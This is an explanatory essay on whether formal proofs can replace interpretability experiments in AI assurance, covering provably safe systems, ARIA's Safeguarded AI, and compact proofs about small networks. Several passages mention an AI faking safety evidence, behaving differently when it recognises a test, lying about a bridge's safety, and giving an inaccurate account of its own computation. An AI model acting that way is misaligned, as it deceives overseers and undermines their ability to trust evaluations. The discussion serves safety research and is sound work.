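### The same function with different contents

Even with perfect arithmetic and a perfect verifier, a proof about outputs may leave open what information a network holds. Here is a second network that returns the larger of two numbers:

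B(a, b) = ½ [ReLU(a + b) − ReLU(−a − b) + ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a)]

The first two terms add up to a + b, and the last two add up to the distance between a and b. Half the sum plus half the distance is the larger number, so A and B give the same result for every a and b, including negative ones.

Their hidden values, which are the activations of their neurons, can be quite different:

| Input (a, b) | Hidden values in A | Hidden values in B | Output of both |
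|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.9) | (0, 0.9, 0) | (1.1, 0, 0, 0.7) | 0.9 |
| (0.5, 0.9) | (0, 0.9, 0) | (1.4, 0, 0, 0.4) | 0.9 |

Network A has the same hidden values in both rows, so nothing in its hidden layer shows whether the smaller number was 0.2 or 0.5. In network B a simple probe can recover it. If h₁ to h₄ are B's hidden values, then

smaller number = ½ (h₁ − h₂ − h₃ − h₄).

This gives ½ (1.1 − 0.7) = 0.2 for the first row and ½ (1.4 − 0.4) = 0.5 for the second.

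Therefore, no proof about inputs and outputs can distinguish A from B, regardless of computing power. A verifier could prove that their outputs match, since the competition's new specification language can refer to more than one network, but this would only confirm that outputs can't be used to distinguish them.

The difference does affect how hard the proof is. When a and b lie between 0 and 1, A has one unstable neuron and B has two. The competition includes a set of 120 problems from Relusplitter, a program that rewrites a network to have more unstable neurons while computing the same function. Some problems in the set use the original networks. Two tools solved all 120, and another solved 33. Slow verification may therefore result from how a network is built, but it does not show what information the network's activations carry.

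B's hidden layer carries information about the smaller number, but B does not use it to produce the output. Replacing B's hidden values in the first row with those in the second changes the probe's reading from 0.2 to 0.5 but leaves the output at 0.9. B therefore does not represent the smaller number for this task by Ayonrinde and Jaburi's criteria. If the hidden layer were part of a larger network, later layers might still use the information.

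### Proofs about the hidden layer

A proof can distinguish the networks if its specification mentions their hidden values. For B, the specification might say that the probe's formula always equals the smaller of a and b. The proof again takes two cases. If a is at least b, the hidden values add up as ½ [(a + b) − (a − b)] = b. If a is less than b, they give ½ [(a + b) − (b − a)] = a. (When a + b is negative, −h₂ takes the place of h₁ and the result is the same.)

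For A, the two rows of the table prove that no probe of any kind can always recover the smaller number. The hidden values are identical in both rows, so a probe must give the same answer for both inputs and be wrong by at least 0.15 on one of them. This proof is stronger evidence than a failed probe experiment, which might only mean that the researchers chose the wrong kind of probe.

The proof also guards against a false conclusion that limited testing could suggest. When a is larger than b, network A's second neuron holds b, which is the smaller number. A researcher who tested only such inputs would find a perfect probe for the smaller number and might conclude that A always keeps it.

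Verifiers can establish some facts about hidden neurons with little extra work, because they compute bounds on those neurons' values while constructing a proof. For example, the bounds show that A's third neuron is always 0 for inputs between 0 and 1. This proves, without an ablation, that removing the neuron would not change A's output on that range.

To prove something less obvious about a hidden layer, a verifier can treat the hidden values as outputs and add the probe's formula as a further layer. Ladner and Althoff similarly combined part of a language model with the replacement network that researchers use to interpret it, forming one network that computes the difference between their outputs. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports certificates about attention heads in GPT-2. In the model's second layer, with inputs allowed to vary by only 0.001, its method certified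 47.9 percent of one kind of query, compared with 0.2 percent for CROWN, the bounding method on which α,β-CROWN builds. These proofs directly concern the model's internals, but they don't settle whether proofs could replace the experiments that test an interpretation.

They also depend on people first deciding what to prove. In the example, someone had to think of the smaller number, choose the layer and write down the formula. This was easy because "the smaller of a and b" has an exact definition. Nobody has an equally exact definition of a model's awareness that it is being tested, and writing specifications for such safety properties is itself a difficult problem.

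## Could assurance rest on proofs alone?

Despite these limits, some researchers want to require proofs before powerful AI systems are allowed to act. Their proposals mostly involve proving things about the software and machines around a large network, or about a program that replaces it, rather than about the network itself.

### Why testing might not be enough

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably safe systems* that an AI more capable than its examiners could manipulate their beliefs or fake evidence that it is safe, so neither self-reports nor experiments can be fully trusted. But even such an AI can't prove a false theorem or do something that is provably impossible. They would therefore let AI write both the code and the proof, but never the proof checker. Checkers can be very small, and one for Metamath, a system for formal mathematics, has about 300 lines of code.

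*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) adds more familiar reasons to distrust testing. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, and the inputs it receives in use may drift away from those in the tests.

Tegmark and Omohundro go further and argue that proof is the only way to guarantee control. They rely on Gödel's completeness theorem, according to which a statement has a proof if it is true in every situation that fits the starting assumptions. If a safety property has no proof, the property fails in some situation that fits the assumptions, and a powerful enough AI may find that situation.

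A claim may be impossible to prove only because the assumptions allow a situation that never occurs. If the assumptions describe a door's lock but not its hinges, nobody can prove that the door stays shut, because the assumptions allow for hinges that fall off. The real hinges may be sound. A missing proof may mean only that the description is incomplete, or that nobody has found the proof yet.

### Guarantees that ignore the network

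It is possible to limit what an AI does without knowing anything about its weights. Suppose an AI agent may spend up to £100 a day. When it requests a payment of y pounds, a small program pays

max(0, min(y, 100 − s)),

where s is the amount already spent that day. No payment exceeds 100 − s, so the day's total never exceeds £100, whatever the agent requests. The proof holds for a malicious agent as well as an honest one, though it doesn't show that either spends the money well.

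Dalrymple and colleagues propose something similar on a much larger scale. They want a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world, and a safety specification, which states what effects are acceptable. A verifier must then prove that, if the world model is right, the AI meets the specification, or at least put an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. They write that such a guarantee is possible "even if the AI system remains uninterpretable".

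A proof needs the world model because people usually care about outcomes, such as collisions, while an AI may output only steering commands. Engineers already write such models by hand for aircraft controllers. The economy or a fragile ecosystem may be too complex for that, so Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to help build the models. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) develops this idea by proposing agents that learn to predict their environment while building a symbolic summary of it for a verifier to analyse.

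Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model could list everything a person might do instead of predicting what they will do. The verifier would then have to show that the AI is safe in every case. This avoids relying on a poor prediction, but a useful AI may be unable to meet such a strict specification.

They also give a simple formula for how errors in the world model weaken a guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a proof that the AI is safe in the model justifies a confidence of at least

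(1 − ε)ⁿ

that it is safe in reality. For 1,000 steps, an ε of one in a million gives 99.9 percent, but an ε of one in a thousand gives only 37 percent. The proof does not supply ε. People have to estimate it by comparing the model with the world.

### Turning a network into a program

Interpretability becomes relevant again when the aim is to replace the network. Tegmark and Omohundro think the inner workings of language models are too messy to verify easily, and expect that the powerful systems people deploy will generally be ordinary programs with proofs attached. In their view, neural networks are powerful because they learn well, and once a network has found a good algorithm, ordinary software can run it just as efficiently.

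They see two ways to get the algorithm into code. First, a language model could write the code itself, much as physicists can write down equations for how objects fall. They worry that an AI able to do this for everything it knows might already be as capable as people, by which point it could be too late. Second, another AI could study the network's internals and extract the algorithm.

The first method resembles a self-report and the second is interpretability, but neither has to describe the network faithfully. If the program replaces the network and someone proves that it meets its specification, it doesn't matter whether the network worked the same way. The assurance then comes from the proof, and interpretability only supplies ideas for programs.

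Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, tried this on small networks with an automated method called MIPS. They used recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and carry a set of activations, the hidden state, from each step to the next. The method has four stages:

1. It searches for the smallest network that performs a task perfectly in tests.
2. It simplifies the weights without changing what the network computes.
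3. It groups the hidden states into clusters and interprets each cluster as a set of bits or whole numbers.
4. It looks for short formulas that reproduce how the network moves from one cluster to another, and writes them as a Python program.

In a network that added binary numbers, about 10,000 hidden states fell into four clusters, enough to encode two bits. If c and d are the next digits of the two numbers and b is the carry, the extracted program computes

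output digit = 1 if an odd number of b, c and d are 1, and otherwise 0

next carry = 1 if b + c + d > 1, and otherwise 0.

This is the binary version of carrying the 1. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude said it had carried the 1, but that description was apparently wrong. Here, the description of the method came from the network's activations.

MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, a leading language model at the time, solved 30 when asked to write a program from examples. MIPS alone solved 13 tasks, GPT-4 Turbo alone solved 11, and neither solved 19. The comparison was uneven because GPT-4 Turbo saw only a pair of ten-item lists, though it had three attempts. The researchers included only tasks that their networks learned perfectly, so in all 30 of its failures, MIPS failed to extract a program from a network that worked. Sometimes noise in the hidden states put a few wrong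 numbers into the tables from which MIPS derived its formulas. In other cases, such as finding the most common number in a list, the network used continuous quantities that did not form clusters.

Michaud and colleagues then proved by hand, in the verification language Dafny, that the extracted program adds any two binary numbers correctly. The proof covers the program, but only tests link the program to the network, which might still fail on, say, very long numbers. Anyone who kept using the network would need further evidence that the program was faithful to it.

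Since then, AI has become far better at writing programs directly. In *Safeguarded AI*, a research programme's thesis from May 2026, Ammann cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit, a job estimated to take human engineers 2 to 17 weeks. The toolkit is much larger than an adder, but people still know how to write that kind of program, so the test does not show that ordinary code could do everything a language model does.

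In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024), who maintains a popular software-testing tool, doubts that assurance could rest on proofs alone. Hatfield-Dodds welcomes verified programs but expects machine learning to remain better at what it does best, so people would still have to deal with the risks of neural networks. Building only tools that answer questions would not be enough either, because a simple loop that keeps asking a tool for the best next action turns it into an agent.

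### The gap between the model and the world

A proof about the physical world depends on a description of it. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), pointed out that a safety proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that current theories are accurate enough in the conditions where AI systems operate. They concede that a more practical difficulty remains, because even perfect physics would not show whether a molecule is toxic, which also depends on facts about human cells.

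Hatfield-Dodds objects that a world model only shifts the problem to showing that the model matches reality. He would rather spend the time working out directly what could go wrong and why. His main example is Tegmark and Omohundro's suggestion that machines for making DNA should require a proof of safety. He says that proving a new sequence is harmless to people would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

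Even for computers, there is a gap between a proof and the actual system. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. Ammann adds that people who receive a proof need a reason to believe it is about the system they are using.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply to the general objection that a world model can include its own uncertainty, which then weakens the guarantee by the right amount. They also argue that if AI systems can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, the world must be predictable enough to model accurately. They add that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

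The second reply is the least convincing, because an AI that wants to cause harm has to predict only the results of its own plan, whereas a verifier has to cover everything that might happen. The third is a good reason to write world models, but even if we accept it, people need evidence for the assumptions, so assurance does not rest on proofs alone.

A better answer to the DNA example is to prove a narrower claim. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens, computers that nobody can log into without the right credentials, and AI chips that stop working outside a permitted area. A DNA machine that rejects a fixed list of sequences only has to compare each order with the list, which requires no theory of the human body. Biologists still have to decide what belongs on the list, and the machine would accept any dangerous sequence they missed.

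### Safeguarded AI in 2026

Safeguarded AI, the largest attempt described here to put these ideas into practice, has also moved towards narrower claims. It is a £59 million programme at ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, and Dalrymple was the programme's first director. Ammann says the original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. The aim was to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through "gatekeepers", systems that verify its safety.

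In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have developed specialised AI and moved its £18 million to software tools for modelling and proof. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models had improved faster than expected and would probably acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. His leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

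ARIA later dropped a planned second round of projects on AI that controls physical systems, and turned to cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme was based on an assumption that AI with dangerous uses might not become openly available, which proved false. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, writes that a timely international consensus on gatekeepers has also become less likely. The programme is due to end in late 2027. ARIA's more recent *Funded projects* page lists a rolling call for cybersecurity proposals.

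The new focus has a good precedent. Ammann cites a programme at DARPA, the American defence research agency, in which verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. Investors have also become interested in proofs about software. *Anthropic’s Series A lead investor, Jaan Tallinn, backs Sequent* (Dina, 2026) describes a start-up whose AI searches for proofs that programs obey safety rules. Clark Barrett, who worked on both Reluplex and the 2024 proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues, co-founded a company with a similar aim. It raised $70 million, according to TrustList's *&Truth raises $70m seed to prove code safe with AI-built proofs*.

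A verified firewall could limit the damage from a dangerous AI without any evidence about what that AI represents internally. But it protects only against attacks that its specification rules out. Ammann expects that as AI produces more of the proofs, trust will come to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to check carefully.

### A formula for being tested

Writing some specifications requires evidence from inside the model. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never offer advice it "believes" to be harmful. They acknowledge that nobody can verify this without a reliable way to extract the chatbot's beliefs.

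Awareness of being tested raises the same problem. To specify that the model never represents a test, someone might require every prompt in some set to score above a threshold on a probe like the one Heidari and colleagues built. They would have to choose the layer, the direction and the threshold, and the proof could still succeed if they chose poorly. If the probe mostly tracked format, like the one Devbunova examined, the theorem would be about formatting rather than awareness of being tested.

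Some direction almost always separates the test prompts from the real ones, so a proof can rarely avoid choosing a direction by showing that none does. A computer could check that claim for a finite list of prompts without any experiment to find the right direction, but it would almost always find the claim false. In a layer with d activations, some linear probe can split any d + 1 prompts into any two groups, unless their activations are arranged in a special way. With 4,000 activations, for example, a probe could separate 4,001 prompts sorted by coin toss.

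The opposite theorem, that some direction does separate the prompts, is therefore easy to prove and means very little. To write a useful specification, researchers have to pick out the directions that matter, which requires knowing how this particular model encodes the idea of a test.

Dalrymple and colleagues also consider specifications in which a trained network stands in for a concept that people can't define. For example, a classifier could serve as the definition of test awareness. A proof that used this definition would be only as relevant as the classifier is accurate, and researchers would have to measure that accuracy by experiment.

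### Specifying behaviour instead

Perhaps nobody needs to define test awareness. It matters mainly because a model that recognises a safety test may behave better in the test than in use, and a specification could rule out that difference directly. Let t be a task, and let c and c′ be two cues, such as an evaluator's typical wording and an ordinary user's. The specification is that for every task and every pair of cues in some set,

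|P(harmful action, given t and c) − P(harmful action, given t and c′)| ≤ δ.

This formula compares the model's behaviour in two situations and does not involve its activations. If someone proved it for a small δ, a test with one cue would be a good guide to behaviour with the other, whether or not the model recognised the test. For this purpose, the proof would make interpretability evidence unnecessary.

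Even if verifiers could handle a large language model, the set of cues would be hard to specify. The model might recognise tests by a detail that nobody had listed, such as an implausible date or file name. The set could not simply include every possible text, because some texts change the task itself. Someone has to find out which details the model responds to, either by varying the prompts or by examining the model's internals.

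The other problem is defining a harmful action. This is easy enough for deleting files outside a given folder or sending data to an address not on an approved list, but much harder for deception. Suppose two AI assistants both say that a bridge is safe when it isn't, one because it is mistaken and the other because it is lying. Their answers are identical, so a specification that covers only the answer can't distinguish the lie from the mistake.

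A specification could forbid both the honest mistake and the lie by requiring every statement to be true, but then the verifier would need a correct model of the bridge. It could instead forbid only the lie, by requiring the assistant to say only what it represents as true. To write it, researchers would first have to find out how the assistant represents what is true.

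## Do proofs about a network depend on understanding it first?

Some specifications mention only a network's outputs, for example that it answers correctly on at least 95 percent of some set of inputs. Writing such a specification doesn't require understanding how the network works, but proving that the network meets it may. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* by interpreting small networks and using what they learned to shorten the proofs.

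### Finding the largest of four numbers

Their networks take four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and return the largest. They use the same basic architecture as language models, cut down to one layer with a single attention head. The researchers trained 151 of them from different random starting points, each on fewer than 2.5 percent of the 16.8 million possible sequences. On average, the networks were correct on 99.92 percent of all sequences.

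The attention head gives each of the four numbers a share of attention. The shares add up to 1, and the head passes on information from each number in proportion to its share. The network then outputs a score for each of the 64 possible answers, and its answer is the one with the highest score.

Gross and colleagues interpreted one network and then confirmed the mechanism in all 151 networks. First, the attention a number receives grows by a factor of about 3.4 each time the number goes up by 1. Second, the head copies what it attends to, so attention to 23 mainly raises the score for the answer 23. For the sequence 20, 23, 21, 11, the shares of attention are about 2, 90, 8 and 0 percent, and 23 gets the highest score by a wide margin. For 22, 23, 22, 22, the share of 23 is only 53 percent, and a small flaw in the copying could produce a wrong answer.

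The order of the numbers hardly matters. Removing the part of the attention calculation that depends on position changed average accuracy from 99.92 to 99.93 percent. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but this matters only when all four numbers are that small, which happens in about 0.01 percent of sequences.

### From a mechanism to a proof

Each of their proofs has two parts. One is a program that takes a network's weights and calculates a percentage. The other is an argument on paper that, for any weights whatsoever, this percentage is never higher than the network's true accuracy. Running the program on a network therefore proves a lower limit, or bound, on its accuracy. (The argument assumes exact arithmetic, and the researchers left rounding errors to later work.)

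Nearly all of the proof is a record of the calculation, so the researchers measure a proof's length by counting arithmetic operations. A compact proof is a short one, and a tight bound is close to the true accuracy.

The simplest program runs the network on every sequence and counts the correct answers. This brute-force proof requires no understanding of the network and gives the exact accuracy, but it takes about 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) operations.

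The cubic proof examines roughly 64³ cases instead of 64⁴. It relies on a theorem that a network with this architecture must be right about a sequence such as 5, 11, 23, 20 if it is right about all of a set of simpler sequences. These keep the largest number, 23, and the last number, 20, and fill the other places from the original using at most one further number. The proof also uses the finding that order hardly matters, so it can assume the worst possible order without losing much.

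Sub-cubic proofs can check only about 64² cases, too few to try every possible third number, so they must use the mechanism. Because attention falls off so steeply, numbers well below the largest have little influence. The program can replace them all with whichever of them would do the most harm, and if the network still gives the right answer, that one check covers every case. Sequences in which another number comes too close to the largest count as errors, although the network gets most of them right. In the network studied most closely, this step alone counts about 6.9 percent of sequences as errors.

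Gross and colleagues call this kind of worst-case assumption pessimal ablation. They set the parts that their interpretation leaves out to whatever values would hurt the network's performance most, whereas an ordinary ablation sets them to zero. The interpretation then gives a guaranteed minimum for the network's performance, because the real values can't be any worse.

They tried 102 strategies: brute force, the cubic proof, and 100 variants of the sub-cubic proof. The table gives averages over the 151 networks.

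| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging trick | 2²¹ | 34.9% | 2¹³ |

A proof's unexplained dimensions are the numbers someone would still need to describe the network's behaviour completely, if the structure the proof assumes is correct. Brute force assumes no structure, so it leaves 64 scores for each of 64⁴ sequences, or 64⁵ = 2³⁰ numbers. The sub-cubic proof leaves about 8,000. Across the 102 strategies, shorter proofs tended to leave fewer dimensions unexplained.

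The averaging trick in the last row shows how knowledge of a network can improve a bound. It deals with the problem that made the first bound on network A too loose, where the same number appeared in two terms. Suppose a program needs the smallest value of f(x, y) + g(y, z) but cannot afford to try every combination of x, y and z. It could minimise the two terms separately, but then y may take a different value in each. If f = y and g = −y, with y between 0 and 1, the sum is always 0, yet the separate minimums add up to −1. A researcher who knows that g hardly depends on z can take its average over z, written ḡ(y), and move that into the first term:

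min(f + g) ≥ min(f + ḡ) + min(g − ḡ)

In the example, this gives 0, which is exact. For the networks, the trick doubled the accuracy the researchers could prove with about the same amount of compute.

But detailed knowledge of the mechanism produced only a small part of the total saving. The cubic proof, which depends mostly on the architecture, is about 4 million times shorter than brute force. The sub-cubic proof is shorter by a further factor of 16, but the accuracy it guarantees is 25 percentage points lower. This further saving should grow with the number of possible inputs at each position. With 50,000 words instead of 64 numbers, going from a cubic to a quadratic number of cases would save a factor of 50,000.

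Across all the strategies, proofs that used more understanding guaranteed less accuracy, because a shorter description of a network leaves out more detail. The benefit of a more faithful interpretation appears only among proofs of similar length. Many of the sub-cubic proofs treat attention as depending only on the size of the number. The more of a network's attention this pattern accounted for, the more accuracy the researchers could prove. In one family of proofs, this relationship explained 41 percent of the variation in provable accuracy between networks.

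### How small errors add up

A proof's bound becomes much looser when it relies on many worst-case assumptions. Suppose a calculation contains 10,000 errors of size 0.01, each equally likely to be positive or negative. They mostly cancel out, and their sum is typically around 1. In the worst case, they all have the same sign and add up to 100. Checking each error would give the actual sum, but a compact proof is supposed to avoid that work.

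Gross and colleagues encountered this when they tried to shorten the attention part of the proof. The network calculates its attention scores by multiplying four matrices, or grids of weights. After they separated out the main patterns, what remained looked like noise. They multiplied the matrices out in full and found that in one network this noise could change the difference between two attention scores by at most 1.85, which is harmless because numbers that differ by 1 have scores about 7 apart.

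To save operations, they then bounded the noise without multiplying everything out. One method gave a limit of 5.67, which is still usable, and another standard method gave 2,732. Considering each matrix separately took fewer operations than the first method but gave a limit of 97. With that limit, the proof cannot rule out that the network attends more to a number 13 below the largest than to the largest itself. Switching from the first method to this one lowered the accuracy they could prove from 67.5 to 31.6 percent, on average over the 151 networks.

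Even a part that the network barely uses can ruin a proof. Some information about the last number bypasses the attention head and has almost no effect on the answer. When the researchers bounded this path with only a standard matrix approximation, they could prove an accuracy of just 0.0003 percent, or about 57 of the 16.8 million sequences.

These results come from a one-layer network, and loose bounds get looser with depth. If each layer loosened the bound by a factor of ten, ten layers would loosen it by a factor of ten billion.

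Gross and colleagues generally regard such failures as signs of incomplete understanding. But they also speculate that there is often no short explanation, at least for people, of why noise doesn't build up from layer to layer. If so, researchers could understand a mechanism as fully as they would normally want to and still be unable to write a short proof. They suggest that future work might replace worst-case guarantees with estimates of typical behavior.

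### Grading rival explanations

If a good interpretation makes a proof shorter or its bound tighter, researchers can use proofs to compare interpretations. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) did this in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, for a task on which earlier researchers had disagreed. They trained 100 networks with one hidden layer to combine permutations, or rearrangements, of five objects. Each network is given two of the 120 possible permutations, x and y, and has to output the single permutation z that has the same effect as carrying out both.

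Chughtai and colleagues (2023) and Stander and colleagues (2024) had given different accounts of how such networks work. In Stander and colleagues' account, each neuron responds in the same way to a whole family of permutations, such as all those that move one particular object to one particular place. Wu and colleagues found further structure that both accounts had missed. In networks that fit their explanation, the score for an answer z depends approximately on

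x⁻¹ · z · y⁻¹

alone, where x⁻¹ is the permutation that undoes x. If z is the right answer, x · y, then everything cancels and the result is the permutation that leaves all five objects in place. The right answer therefore has the same score for every x and y, and the wrong answers always have the same set of scores. Checking one pair is as good as checking all 14,400.

Since real networks follow this pattern only approximately, the program builds an idealised network that follows it exactly. It calculates how far ahead the right answer is in the idealised network, and the most that the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones. Wherever the lead is larger than that difference, the real network must be right. A false explanation makes the idealised network a poor match, so the program proves a lower accuracy, but it never overstates the real network's accuracy.

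Brute force took 2.20 seconds per network on average and proved an accuracy of 100 percent. The program based on Wu and colleagues' explanation took 0.75 seconds. It proved a bound close to 100 percent for about half of the networks and 0 for the others, for an average of 50.4 percent. A program based on Stander and colleagues' account proved 0 percent for every network.

When Wu and colleagues inspected the networks with poor bounds, they found that many didn't work the way they had proposed. The average bound for the 55 networks that did appear to work that way was 91.7 percent. Trying to write the proofs had therefore revealed a gap in their understanding. Checking for the features that earlier researchers had described would not have revealed this gap, because all 100 networks had them.

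Earlier interventions had not settled the question either. Wu and colleagues repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that could not work the way the earlier paper described, and the results were still in the same direction.

A high bound is strong evidence for an explanation, but a low one is only weak evidence against it. Stander and colleagues' observations about individual neurons were largely correct but led to no useful bound. Someone also has to turn the explanation into a program, and a clumsy translation may lose accuracy even if the explanation is correct.

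In these studies, researchers found the mechanisms with ordinary interpretability methods and then used proofs to test how much their accounts explained, so proof did not replace interpretation. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) likewise describes compact proofs as a way to evaluate explanations from other methods. The theorem itself establishes only that a network reaches a certain accuracy. The evidence about its mechanism comes from using a particular explanation to prove this with little computation.

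### Longer inputs and larger networks

Brute force quickly becomes impossible because each additional input multiplies the number of sequences. Gross and colleagues also trained networks to find the largest of 5, 10 or 20 numbers. For 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, roughly 2⁷⁰ times as many as training the language model GPT-3 took. The cubic proof took less than two minutes and proved average accuracies of 94.1 percent for 5 numbers, 91.4 percent for 10 and 88.4 percent for 20.

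However, the researchers could estimate from a sample of sequences that the networks for 20 numbers were right about 99.5 percent of the time. In *40* (Filan, 2025), a podcast interview with Gross, the host asks why anyone would want a proof when sampling is so easy. One reason they discuss is that a sample may miss rare inputs on which a network behaves very badly. A bound of 88.4 percent doesn't rule out such inputs either, since they could all be among the other 11.6 percent. Gross replies that the same proofs can give more weight to the inputs that matter most, or limit the number of failures, because they deal with groups of inputs separately. He concedes that the resulting bounds might be much worse.

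Longer inputs are also an easier test than larger networks. Wu and colleagues mention a 2024 study of networks that add numbers on a clock face as one step towards more realistic components. In that study, Yip and colleagues interpreted a layer of ReLUs as approximating an integral, which let them bound the error in linear time, so doubling the size of the problem only doubles the work.

Gross told Filan that the main obstacle to proofs about larger networks is noise. Some noise comes from parts of a network that do nothing useful, which further training might remove. *Evaluating Explanations* lists a forthcoming study of this approach by Jaburi, Mehta and colleagues, who fine-tune networks to match their interpretations. Other noise comes from parts that matter for a different task, so they can't simply be deleted. For example, a network may store many features as directions that barely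 overlap, but confirming this means comparing every pair, which takes about 500 billion comparisons for a million features. Gross suggests rearranging such directions systematically so that their overlap is easy to bound.

Either method would produce a proof about the altered network rather than the original.

Gross said in the interview that he had not yet met any fundamental obstacle to larger proofs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi wrote in the same year that nobody knew how to get informative bounds for much larger models. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) funded the study by Gross and colleagues but is more pessimistic. In *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, ARC calls provable guarantees for large networks unworkable as a long-term goal, though it considers compact proofs a useful step towards alternatives.

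### Could a computer find short proofs that nobody understands?

Some proofs about networks don't require an interpretation. The verifiers for the collision-avoidance networks worked without one, but for larger networks such tools usually prove only local specifications. Gross and colleagues wanted bounds that hold over all inputs. Gross believes that finding a reasonably sized proof of such a bound is "understanding-complete", meaning that nobody can do it without understanding the network.

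Even if a compact proof depends on understanding the network, a person doesn't have to do the understanding. The proof's length reflects only the work needed to check it, so an AI could search for a proof for as long as necessary and hand over only the result. Gross's slides for a 2024 talk, *Compact Proofs* (Topos Institute), give automation as a reason to want a measure of understanding, because people would need a trustworthy way to automate interpretability if human-level AI arrived tomorrow. An AI's description of a neuron may sound convincing and be wrong, but a flawed proof would fail the check, and a valid one could be graded by its length and its bound.

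Gross told Filan about a project that comes close to automating the whole process. It uses a crosscoder, a replacement network that describes the activations of all layers with one shared set of features. The proof would proceed roughly as follows:

1. List the features that the crosscoder assigns to every input in a dataset.
2. Calculate from this list how accurate the model would be if the crosscoder were perfect.
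3. Bound how far the features are from reproducing the real inputs.
4. Bound how much that error could grow on its way through the model.

The last step saves work only if the effects of different features are roughly additive. The program could then run each feature through the model once, instead of running every input. The program would also have to deal with compounding errors. Nobody would need to know what the features meant.

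Gross and colleagues found a small example of what an automated search might leave out. Their sub-cubic proofs rely on a single pattern dominating the network's attention, but not on that pattern rising steadily with the size of the number. The researchers warn that an automated system looking for proofs of the same length could therefore omit this second fact, which a person needs to understand that the network finds the largest number by attending more to larger ones.

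A tighter limit on proof length might force a program to use such facts, but not to present them in a form that people recognise. Even the sub-cubic proof for a tiny network involves 2 million operations. People who trusted the checker and the specification could accept such a proof as assurance of the network's accuracy without understanding it, but they would have to interpret the proof to learn how the network worked.

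## Can a proof replace the experiments that test an interpretation?

Gross and colleagues proved theorems about a network's accuracy and used interpretation to shorten the proofs. Researchers could also prove claims about the interpretation itself, for example that a circuit gives nearly the same outputs as the whole network, or that a replacement network stays close to the part of the model it imitates. They usually test such claims by comparing the two on a sample of inputs, and a proof could replace that test.

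A sample can easily miss a disagreement. Suppose a network computes

f(x) = x + 10 · max(0, x − 0.9),

and a researcher claims that the first term is the circuit and the second does nothing. At x = 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the circuit and the network agree exactly. But the difference between them is 10 · max(0, x − 0.9), which rises to 1 at x = 1. A verifier that bounds the difference for every x between 0 and 1 cannot overlook this.

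### Joining a network to its circuit

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply this idea to networks that process images. They copy the candidate circuit, connect the copy to the full network so that both receive the same input, and treat the pair as one larger network. A standard verifier, α,β-CROWN, then tries to prove that

|circuit(z) − network(z)| ≤ δ

for every picture z in a region, where δ is the disagreement they are willing to tolerate. The region contains all pictures that differ from a given one by at most a small amount in each pixel. In the circuit's copy, they set everything outside the circuit to a constant, usually zero.

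Setting the parts outside the circuit to zero is arbitrary, because they may never be zero in normal use. A second guarantee instead lets them take the values they would have for any picture z in the region, while the circuit processes one fixed picture x. The verifier has to show that the output stays within δ of the network's output for x for every z in the region, so one proof covers infinitely many patching experiments.

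This patching guarantee is weak when the region is small. The parts outside the circuit then keep nearly the values they had for x, so they still carry most of the information about the picture. In one run that required both guarantees, a circuit with no parts passed, and Hadad and colleagues excluded it from their results. An empty circuit gives the network's output for a neighbouring picture, which is close enough if the output hardly changes within the region.

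### How small is a minimal circuit?

The whole network always matches itself, so a guarantee says little unless the circuit is small. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four meanings of "minimal" with a toy network of six parts. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1, and it combines its parts with XOR, which returns 1 if an odd number of them are 1:

v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ XOR x₂, v₆ = 0.

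Equal parts cancel out, so the network returns x₂. A circuit works if its parts also combine to x₂ for all four possible inputs.

| Kind of minimality | What it requires of a working circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | There is at least one part whose removal breaks it | v₁ to v₆ |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any part or group of parts breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
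| Cardinally minimal | No working circuit has fewer parts | v₁ |

(The paper's own example of the weakest kind is v₁ to v₅. But removing any one of those five parts breaks the circuit, so it is locally minimal too.)

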